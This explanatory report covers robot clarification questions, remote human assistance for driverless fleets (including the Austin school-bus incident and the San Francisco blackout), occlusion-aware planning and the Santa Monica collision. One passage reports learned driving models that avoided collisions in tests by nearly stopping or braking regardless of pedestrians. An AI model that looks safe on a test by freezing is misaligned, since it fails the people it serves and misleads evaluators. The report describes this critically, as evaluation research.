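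*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) presents a method for deciding what to ask when a robot must choose between similar objects. The robot asks about the single feature, such as colour or shape, with the highest information gain. If several features tie, it asks about the one that people remember best. In the paper's survey of 1,200 people, printed text and colour generally ranked near the top, while material and size ranked near the bottom.

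For a shelf of books, the method produced the question "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" A vision-language model without this guidance mentioned that there were several books, named one of them and asked which to bring. The robot identified the right object from the answer 88.5 percent of the time with the new method and 79.4 percent with the unguided model. When the unguided model was required to ask about one feature of its choice, the figure was 73.7 percent. These results cover a single question in scenes where one well-chosen feature was enough to identify the object, and they assume that the robot had detected every object correctly.

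People can also learn what a robot knows from its questions. In an online study for *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), 50 participants used only a robot's questions to work out correctly what it had and had not learned, though the researchers had designed the questions to reveal this. The robot's reply to an answer should also make clear what it has learned. A participant in *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of people teaching a household robot where things belong, complained that "Okay, I've remembered it" didn't show what the robot had remembered. Repeating the answer ("the blue mug goes on the top shelf") would also let the user correct a mistake before the robot acts on it.

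### What interruptions cost people

The timing of a robot's questions can matter as much as their number. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a computer interrupted people either in the middle of a task or at a natural break. When interrupted in the middle, people worked more slowly, made more errors, and felt more discomfort and anxiety. A robot that can safely wait should therefore hold its question until the person reaches a break.

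However, people differ in when they want to be asked. In *EgoAsk*, one participant enjoyed chatting while tidying and found questions afterwards more intrusive. Another preferred to answer later "in a comfortable place", even though remembering took some effort. A third had already moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first. One participant wanted a way to pause the questions when busy, which is easy to provide as long as the robot can do something safe in the meantime.

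A robot that never asks for help also burdens people. In the outdoor study with the Spot robot, participants reported the highest workload when the robot sent no requests, averaging 52 on a standard questionnaire. The average was 44 with the fixed rule, which sent frequent requests, and 39 with the learned policy, which sent fewer. Without requests, people had to keep watching the robot to see whether it was stuck.

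Sometimes a robot can infer the answer from people's actions. In a second mode, Fang and colleagues' drone predicts which task its human partner is heading for from the partner's position and direction of movement. In tests with a person driving a ground robot, its top guess was right 95 percent of the time. The pair finished 25 percent sooner than when the drone always went to the nearest task.

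A robot can also ask less if it remembers the answers. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a household robot that helps the same person over several days and stores each answer for later use. The robot helped more accurately than versions that never asked. A calculation that counts only the benefit to the current task undervalues such questions, because one answer about where the mugs go can help every day.

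To penalise excessive questions, He and colleagues propose a measure called *clarification utility*:

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per task}}$$

A robot that never asks and is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.60, while one that asks before every task and is always right scores only 0.50. An extra question raises the score only if the expected number of additional successes it brings is greater than the current score. At a score of 0.60, a question that helps with just one task must therefore raise that task's chance of success by more than 60 percentage points. That may be a reasonable standard for a robot choosing which mug to fetch, but it is far too strict for one deciding whether a bowl is safe to microwave.

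## Running remote human help for a fleet of vehicles

A household robot can ask the person in the room, but a driverless car usually has to ask someone in a distant office who also answers questions from the rest of the fleet. How long the car waits therefore depends partly on whether other cars need help at the same time.

Much of the public information about remote human help for vehicle fleets comes from letters that seven companies sent to Edward Markey, a United States senator, in February and March 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the service for Aurora's driverless lorries. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox sent the other six letters, about their own services.

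### One request, from question to movement

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a lorry that has stopped in its lane, and can't tell whether the lorry is parked or waiting in traffic. Going by Waymo's letter, a request for help would go roughly like this:

1. The car sends a question and its camera images to the remote assistance service. It keeps control of its own steering and brakes throughout.
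2. Software passes the question to a free agent who has passed the company's test for that type of question.
3. The images typically take about 0.15 seconds to reach a centre in the United States, or 0.25 seconds to reach one abroad.
4. The agent looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path around the lorry. On average, the car has its answer "a matter of seconds" after asking.
5. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors now detect. If a cyclist is about to enter the suggested path, the car waits.
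6. The car pulls out, and the agent becomes free for another request.

The lorry may also drive off before the agent replies, and then the car no longer needs an answer. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests on their own before an agent answers.

In *remote driving*, unlike remote assistance, the human steers and brakes over the link, so any delay in the link also delays the braking. If it takes half a second for the images to arrive and the command to return, a car moving at 10 mph (16 km/h) travels more than 2 metres before it responds. Six of the seven companies say their staff don't drive the vehicles. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, so staff can move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026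 it had used the tool only in training.

The table combines the letters with delay figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the investigation.

| Company | What the human can do | One-way delay | If the link fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No figure given | The lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
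| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve the car's own | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Letter doesn't say |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to the human, 80 ms back | The car moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | The car comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, or drive at low speed | No figure given | Letter doesn't say |
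| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | The car drives on until it can pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | The car can pull over by itself |

Markey's office treats the spread in these delays as a safety concern. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. When a stopped car requests help, the difference between 150 and 250 milliseconds hardly matters, because the human takes seconds to answer. The scene can change in those seconds, so the car's own check before it moves matters more than the speed of the link.

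### Staffing, and what the companies won't disclose

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, and the others are in Arizona and Michigan. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and the emergency services. The fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 cars by August 2026, according to Entrepreneur.

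All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often humans help their vehicles. Most called the information confidential, and May Mobility added that companies' figures aren't comparable. Waymo also argued that the number of requests reveals little about how well its cars drive, since most requests never need an answer. That is a fair objection to counting every request, but not to reporting how often a car had to wait for a human, how long it waited, or what share of the answers were wrong. Waymo's letter gives none of these figures. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

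The number of agents sets only a loose upper limit on how often the cars request help. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could answer about 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so that would be about one request every three miles. On that assumption the real rate must be lower, but it could be slightly lower or a hundred times lower.

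Markey's office also objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a local driving licence, although traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo says it trains them in American road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to its staff in the United States.

### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in which a remote helper in Michigan gave a self-driving vehicle a wrong answer.

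In daylight and clear weather, a school bus had stopped to pick up children on a street with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of a bus. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

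The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent said no. Markey's office suggests that a slow link may have given the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely, because the stop arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it drove past. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "no" could mean either that the vehicle is something else or that its signals are off.

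All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice, and his office argues that this incident casts doubt on the claim. A car can reject advice that conflicts with something it has detected, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. In Austin, the car requested help with something it hadn't established itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Waymo's agents don't steer the car, as the company says, but an agent's "No" can still determine whether it goes.

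A car can use the answer better by combining it with its own evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car is 90 percent sure the signals are active and that agents get such questions wrong 2 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 buses, 900 have active signals, and the agents wrongly answer "no" for 18 of them. They correctly answer "no" for 98 of the other 100. So 18 of the 116 buses that get a "no", or about 16 percent, have active signals. That is far too many for the car to drive past, so it should stay where it is and ask a second agent. If the second agent also says no, the chance that the signals are active falls to about 0.4 percent, provided both agents haven't misread the same unclear image.

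#### The recall

Waymo had already changed its software to deal with school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles because a software fault could make them slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. Waymo had finished installing the update that fixed the fault by 17 November, eight weeks before the Austin incident.

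It was one of 24 violations that the Austin school district had counted by mid-January, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer points out that none of the incidents involved a collision and maintains that the cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. The safety engineer Philip Koopman disagrees in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimating that Waymo's cars commit this violation perhaps ten times as often as human drivers.

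In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). NHTSA is still investigating the causes, so it isn't clear how many incidents involved a wrong answer from a human.

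### The San Francisco blackout

Three weeks before the wrong answer in Austin, remote agents answered Waymo's cars in San Francisco too late. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends an agent a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply.

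Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose well above normal, agents took longer to reply, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and began to park its cars or call them back.

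Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. One car could log several stops, though some reports described the total as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In over 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops.

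Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so the cars could evidently handle most dark junctions. The confirmation requests, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, became the bottleneck.

The delays also affected emergency services. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency department called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

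Experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. In its filing, Waymo instead blames a backlog of requests. The cause matters for the design because the cars respond differently to a lost link and a delayed reply. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car that loses its link finds a place to pull over. The cars waiting at junctions during the blackout apparently still had a link. Their requests were in a queue, and according to the filing, the cars are designed to wait until an agent deals with the request.

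### How the backlog grows

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a queue can build up. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they handle 140 a minute. The 30 seconds is an assumption, and the example counts only requests that need a human answer. If 130 requests arrive each minute at random moments, the average wait for an agent is only a few seconds. If 160 arrive each minute, the agents fall behind by 20 a minute:

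| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100 | 0.7 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 4.3 minutes |

The queue remains after the surge ends. If requests then fall to 100 a minute, the queue shrinks by 40 a minute, and the agents need another 15 minutes to clear the 600 waiting requests.

The table assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a car waiting for an answer may not send another request. If a fleet of 3,000 cars sends the 160 requests a minute and waiting cars send no more, the queue levels off at about 300 cars. If each moving car sends requests twice as often, more than half of the fleet ends up stopped. A stopped car can also block others, which may then need help.

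A company can normally run a large fleet with few agents because its cars get into difficulty at different times. If cars request help independently and the average is 100 requests a minute, chance will rarely push the number above 130. In a disaster the requests are *correlated*: one cause makes many cars request help at once. In a blackout, for example, every car that reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out faces the same problem. Doubling the fleet then doubles the surge, whereas the random variation in independent requests would grow more slowly than the fleet.

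A disaster can also reduce the company's capacity to help. It may cut off the mobile network, and traffic jams slow the crews who retrieve stranded cars. Waymo's own buildings lost power during the blackout, so it began returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm, two hours before the surge in requests.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith adds that a company can make delays worse by managing its queue of help requests badly. In pictures from the blackout, some Waymo cars were blocking others, so an agent who helped the car at the back first would have achieved nothing.

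### Waymo's changes and the critics' replies

Waymo now has an alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark part of a city as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context, so they request fewer confirmations. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but they couldn't say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

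At the hearing, Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, said Waymo needed more remote staff and a way to call on many more in an emergency. The fire and emergency departments wanted to send notices of areas to avoid straight to Waymo's software, but Waymo would not commit to this. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect first responders to a human within 30 seconds.

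Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout was a failure of operational management and that Waymo should have suspended its service earlier. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, calls for federal rules requiring backup remote staff. Both want companies to meet extra conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

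Waymo's new alert and blackout maps should help with another power cut, but they address only one cause of a surge. A map of dark traffic signals would not have helped on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. Entrepreneur reported that as they tried to leave, Waymo's cars blocked junctions, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours.

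### Comparing the remedies

In the worked example, ten extra agents would raise capacity from 140 to 160 requests a minute and stop the queue from growing. But a surge of 320 a minute would need 160 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. A company could keep trained people on call, though they would have to start within minutes. Extra agents also could not help cars that had lost their connection. Another way to match demand to staff is to limit the number of cars in service. Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and can reduce the number of robotaxis available when their workload is high.

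Answering the most urgent requests first can greatly reduce the harm that the queue causes, though it doesn't increase the number of requests answered. A car blocking an ambulance should come before one waiting at the kerb, and the car at the front of a jam before the ones behind it. To do this, the company has to consider how the cars block one another, and it needs an emergency hotline that somebody answers. If the surge continues, this ordering will make the least urgent cars wait even longer, so they should be parked out of the way.

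Applying one answer to many cars can remove most of a correlated surge. If 100 of the 160 requests each minute are about dark signals, one decision for the whole district leaves only 60, well within the agents' capacity. But a mistake also reaches every car. If Waymo had shared the agent's answer in Austin with other cars approaching the same bus, they might all have driven past the children. An agent should therefore share only facts that are the same for every car, such as that the power is out in a district. Each car must still check whether its own junction is clear and whether a police officer is directing traffic there. The shared answer also needs an expiry time, because the power will come back.

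The fourth remedy is a safe default, an action the car takes by itself if no answer arrives in time. It is the only one of the four that still works when the network is down, so designers should settle it first and treat the others as improvements. Aurora requires that a lorry's safety not depend on anyone responding to its request.

The right default depends on the question. A car at a dark signal should ask before it enters the junction. It could wait at the stop line for, say, 20 seconds and then take its turn as at any four-way stop, provided that its sensors show a clear way across. If it can't establish that the way is clear, it should look for a place to pull over instead of waiting in the lane. For a school bus, a time limit would be dangerous, because the lack of an answer doesn't show that the children have finished crossing. The car should stay where it is until it detects that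 the bus has switched off its lights and folded in its stop arms, or has driven away.

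## Proceeding when part of the scene stays hidden

Sometimes a car has to pass an obstacle before its sensors can detect what is behind it. The delivery car, for example, has to pass the parked van slowly enough and with enough room to avoid hitting anyone who steps out from behind it.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three crashes from 2023 and 2024 in which a driverless Waymo car collided with a road user hidden by another vehicle. The three were a car hidden by a bus, a cyclist hidden by a delivery truck, and a turning vehicle hidden by an SUV. The injuries were minor.

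### Planning around someone who may not be there

*Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, 2026) divides the scene into space the car sees is empty, space occupied by something it has detected, and unresolved space, the only place a hidden road user can be. The car's planner puts imaginary road users in the unresolved space, with cars in lanes and pedestrians on crossings and footpaths. The most important ones are at the edge nearest the car's path, because they could get in its way soonest.

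The planner then calculates the area each imaginary road user could occupy at each later moment, called their *reachable set*. A child who runs at up to 2.5 metres a second could be anywhere within 1.25 metres of the van's corner after half a second, and within 5 metres after two seconds. By then the set covers the whole lane. If the car had to stay out of the set for the full length of its plan, it could never pass the van.

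The car can pass because it keeps scanning the road as it drives. If a child comes out, the car will detect her and can brake; otherwise it can carry on. So at every step the plan only needs a fallback manoeuvre, normally hard braking, that avoids every position a hidden road user could reach in the meantime. This is called *contingency planning*.

Nyberg and colleagues' planner builds a tree of possible speeds over the next five seconds and keeps a branch only if it meets two conditions. The "hope" condition is that the car hits nothing if visible traffic moves as predicted and nobody new appears. The "prepare" condition is that the car could still brake safely to a stop from the end of the branch, whatever any road user then did. The car follows the remaining branch that is smoothest and closest to its target speed. If none remains, it carries out the fallback it checked in the previous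 planning cycle, 0.2 seconds earlier. A car that starts in a safe state therefore always has a checked way to stop, provided that it detects everything in its line of sight and hidden road users follow the traffic rules.

A car can shrink the reachable sets by remembering what it saw earlier. A cyclist can't be behind the van now if the only way to get there crosses road the car has just seen empty. Tan and colleagues trace each imaginary road user back through earlier frames and discard any that would have been visible. In eight scenes from Waymo's public driving data, using 20 earlier frames instead of one ruled out 18 percent of the imaginary vehicles and 22 percent of the imaginary pedestrians. About four-fifths remain, so the car still has to slow down.

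### How fast the car can go

If the fallback is to brake, the car's speed depends on how much room it has. A car travelling at speed $v$ covers $v\tau$ during its reaction time $\tau$. It then brakes with deceleration $a$, which takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$. The stopping distance is therefore

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The table uses a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

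| Speed | Reacting | Braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 mph (20 km/h) | 2.8 m | 2.2 m | 5.0 m |
| 15 mph (24 km/h) | 3.4 m | 3.2 m | 6.6 m |
| 17 mph (27 km/h) | 3.8 m | 4.1 m | 7.9 m |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 5.6 m | 8.9 m | 14.5 m |

If a person might step out 5 metres ahead, the delivery car can go no faster than about 20 km/h. At its original 30 km/h, it would need about 9 metres to stop.

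A row of parked cars is harder, because somebody could come out of any gap, including one right beside the front bumper. What saves the car is that the person needs time to reach its path. Suppose the car passes $w$ metres from the row and a child runs out at speed $u$, so she reaches its path after $w/u$ seconds. If she appears so close that the front of the car has already gone by, the car can't run into her, although she may run into its side. If she appears any further ahead, the car must be able to stop before it reaches her. Its stopping distance must therefore be no longer than the distance it would cover in $w/u$ seconds, which gives

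$$v \le 2a\left(\frac{w}{u} - \tau\right)$$

With 1.5 metres of clearance and a child running at 2.5 m/s, the maximum safe speed is 1.4 m/s, or 5 km/h, which is walking pace. A 200-metre street would take nearly two and a half minutes, instead of the 24 seconds it takes at 30 km/h. With less than 1.25 metres of clearance, no speed is low enough.

The limit is very sensitive to both numbers. If the planner assumes that people walk out at 1.4 m/s, the car can go at 29 km/h. If it still allows for a running child but keeps 2.5 metres away from the parked cars, the car can go at 25 km/h. On a street with room to spare, moving one metre further from the parked cars raises the limit about as much as assuming that no child will run.

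### The freezing robot problem

A robot that guards against everything people might do may be unable to move at all. This is called the *freezing robot problem*. The name comes from Trautman and Krause's 2010 paper on crowds, *Unfreezing the robot*, which later work such as *Frozone* (2020) cites. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that overcautious predictions of where each person could go may together leave the robot no clear path. Perfect predictions wouldn't solve this, because a robot that doesn't expect people to make room for it would still take highly evasive action.

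Cooperation from pedestrians is little help to a car passing a parked van. People in a crowd can see a robot and step aside, but a child behind the van may not know the car is there.

Freezing can also look like safety in test results. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models in simulations where pedestrians emerged from behind vehicles. Before further training, one of the models, LAW, had no collisions with pedestrians in 163 simulated drives, but it also never got past the pedestrian's crossing point because it had almost stopped moving. The researchers detected this by rerunning each scene without the pedestrian, and LAW hardly moved there either.

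When the researchers trained another model, ReCogDrive, without these paired scenes, the share of its planned paths that avoided a collision rose from 75 to 94 percent. But its progress score on the empty scenes fell from 0.67 to 0.22, because it had learned to brake whether or not anybody was there. Anyone judging an occlusion-aware car should therefore ask for both its collision-avoidance rate and its progress score on empty scenes.

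### Limiting the assumptions to reasonable ones

One way to avoid freezing is to limit what a hidden road user is assumed to do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) presents *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), mathematical rules that define safe distances and how each road user must respond when a distance becomes unsafe. If every car on a multi-lane road responds properly, the rules guarantee that none of them collide.

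The paper accepts that "but I couldn't see him" is often a poor excuse, even though it is often true. RSS still lets a car make reasonable assumptions about what it can't see, such as a limit on how fast a hidden car would be going. A car that assumed every hidden position held a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed would drive far too defensively. The car's duty to respond to a hidden road user starts at the *exposure time*, when that road user first comes into view.

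What a car may assume about pedestrians depends on the road. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must be cautious around them. On some other roads, a car may assume that people on the pavement will not suddenly run out. If a pedestrian waiting at a red light steps out too close for an approaching car to stop, the car is not responsible for the collision, but it must stop if it has room.

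The paper's numbers need checking before anyone adopts them. It assumes a half-second delay and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 m/s², so a pedestrian standing still could move 50 centimetres before stopping. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres, but the same assumptions produce only about 5.

RSS determines who is responsible for a collision, but following it does not guarantee that nobody gets hurt. If the rules assume that hidden pedestrians walk, a car may pass the parked row at 29 km/h, hit a child who runs out, and still have met every requirement. The assumed pedestrian speed should therefore be higher outside a school at drop-off time than on the same street at night.

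### Planning on the probability instead

A worst-case planner treats those two times alike unless somebody changes its assumptions. A probabilistic planner adjusts by itself because it weighs the chance that somebody is there against the delay from slowing down. Tan and colleagues mention one by Hubmann and others that models driving past an obstruction as a POMDP, including hidden vehicles in the state and accounting for what the car will be able to see later. Such a planner can slow the car a little for a small risk, whereas a worst-case rule can only allow or forbid a speed.

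Many POMDP planners work by sampling possible futures, and Nyberg and colleagues object that these planners struggle to handle rare events safely. Suppose a child runs out once in a thousand passes and the planner samples 100 futures. About nine times in ten, none of the samples contains a child, and the planner drives as if the risk were zero. It can sample dangerous futures more often and give each one less weight, but it still needs a realistic estimate of how often children run out, which a worst-case planner doesn't need.

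A planner can combine the two approaches, using the worst case to set what the car must be able to survive and probabilities to set how much extra margin it keeps. Nyberg and colleagues' planner uses only the worst-case limit. It picks the plan that is best if nobody appears, so the car tends to drive about as fast as emergency braking allows and would have to brake very hard if someone did appear. For future work, they suggest weighing several possible scenarios by their probability.

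### How recent planners have performed

Nyberg and colleagues tested three versions of their planner in a simulation of a car driving over the crest of a hill. The car's target speed was 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the crest cut its view ahead from 50 metres to 15. Given its reaction time and brakes, the car could stop within 15 metres only if it was travelling at about 11 m/s or slower.

The first version ignored hidden traffic, kept close to its target speed and could not stop in time for a stationary vehicle beyond the crest. The second had a separate safety filter that checked each plan against possible hidden vehicles. The filter did nothing for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not a vehicle was there. If the road was clear, the car accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again. The full planner slowed down smoothly before the crest and could still stop for the hidden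 vehicle. This was one simple scenario with motion in one dimension, but it illustrates why adding a safety guarantee after planning can make the ride uncomfortable. Braking hard when the road is clear also creates a risk for the traffic behind.

*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a changing speed limit for the car from the reachable sets of imaginary vehicles, then optimises an exploratory path and a fallback path together. Simulations and real-world experiments at junctions with a blocked view supported the method.

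Tan and colleagues tested the worst case with a program that searches for the hidden vehicle whose movements would do the most harm to the car's trip, even after the car makes its best response. In six of the eight scenes, the program found a vehicle that would have hit the car on its planned path, but the car could avoid all six by responding. In the other two, it found no law-abiding vehicle that would cause a collision. The search covers a limited number of movements, so it cannot prove that there is no danger. It is most useful for identifying which hidden vehicles matter, since the car need only change its speed slightly for many that cross its planned path.

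The models Luo and colleagues tested have no explicit reachable sets and learn from examples how to drive past an obstruction. After five rounds of training, the share of planned paths that avoided a collision rose from 39 to 77 percent for one of these models, ReCogDrive. Most of the gain came from slowing down before the obstruction. ReCogDrive's score for this rose from 0.30 to 0.63, while its score for braking harder once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.05 to 0.19.

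The researchers then tested the model in a full-size car on a test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The car passed the dummy safely in one of five trials with the original model and four of five with the trained one. When the dummy appeared, the car was typically travelling at 4.0 m/s with the original model, 1.9 seconds from the crossing point, and at 2.9 m/s with the trained model, 3.6 seconds away. With a version that had been trained further and had done best in simulation, the car was going faster than with either of the others and succeeded only twice. Five trials are too few for precise rates, but the car's speeds when the dummy appeared fit the results well.

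### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving empty at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went around its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV.

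The car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. The weather was clear and the road dry. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, police said she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard.

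Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo says the difference demonstrates its system's safety benefit.

Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that the model measures only how a driver reacts once the child is visible. He argues that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier, because children stepping out between vehicles are normal at school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older ones have much better safety records, and that a careful driver might have taken a different route.

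The stopping-distance formula can test both arguments. If the car needed 0.5 seconds to react and braked at 7 m/s², it travelled about 7.4 metres from where the girl came into view while slowing from 17 to 6 mph. It needed 7.9 metres to stop, about half a metre more than it had. Waymo has not given the actual reaction time or distance. Whatever they were, a car that started at 15.9 mph or less would have stopped before reaching her, assuming constant braking, the same reaction time and the same distance when she came into view. The car would therefore not have hit her at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left. Even a slightly later arrival might have missed her, because she was coming from the car's left and had almost passed its right-hand side.

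Waymo's comparison is plausible. An impact at 14 mph implies that the human driver would start braking about 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo car did, and a car travelling at the 25 mph limit would have hit her at about 22 mph even with the Waymo car's faster reactions. But in the model, the human driver also starts at 17 mph. On the same assumptions, a driver with those slower reactions who had already slowed to 13 mph would have stopped in time. Koopman's argument is therefore stronger if careful drivers pass that queue at 13 mph, but neither he nor Waymo gives measurements of how fast they go.

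The published facts don't establish that the car was speeding moments before the crash. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that it probably was, since it was doing 17 mph so soon after a 15 mph zone. But on the assumptions above, the car had about 5 metres between the end of the zone and the point where the girl came into view, enough to go from 15 to 17 mph with ordinary acceleration. Speeding up there, beside a queue of cars outside a school, would have been legal but hard to call cautious.

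NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the Waymo car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was close to the school, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. It is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they keep to speed limits. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary account in March. In October, NHTSA (2026) began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones.

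## Stopping, and finding a safe place to stop

A car that can always brake in time won't hit what is in front of it, but it may stop in a fast lane or across a motorway ramp. The stop is meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*. That name is misleading, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, because J3016 requires only that the condition reduce the risk of a crash, not minimize it.

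*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings isn't a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends well. The car therefore has to plan a stop much as it would plan to overtake, by choosing a place, checking the way there and predicting what the traffic behind will do.

The definition also depends on what the ADS can do at the time. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society commentary proposes separating the *attainable* condition, the best the ADS can reach in its present state, from the *expected* condition, which a working ADS could reach on that road in that vehicle. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may meet both conditions. The two conditions differ for the car that lost its sensors when it hit a deer, because a working ADS could have reached the shoulder.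 Without this distinction, any car that could stop somewhere would qualify as Level 4.

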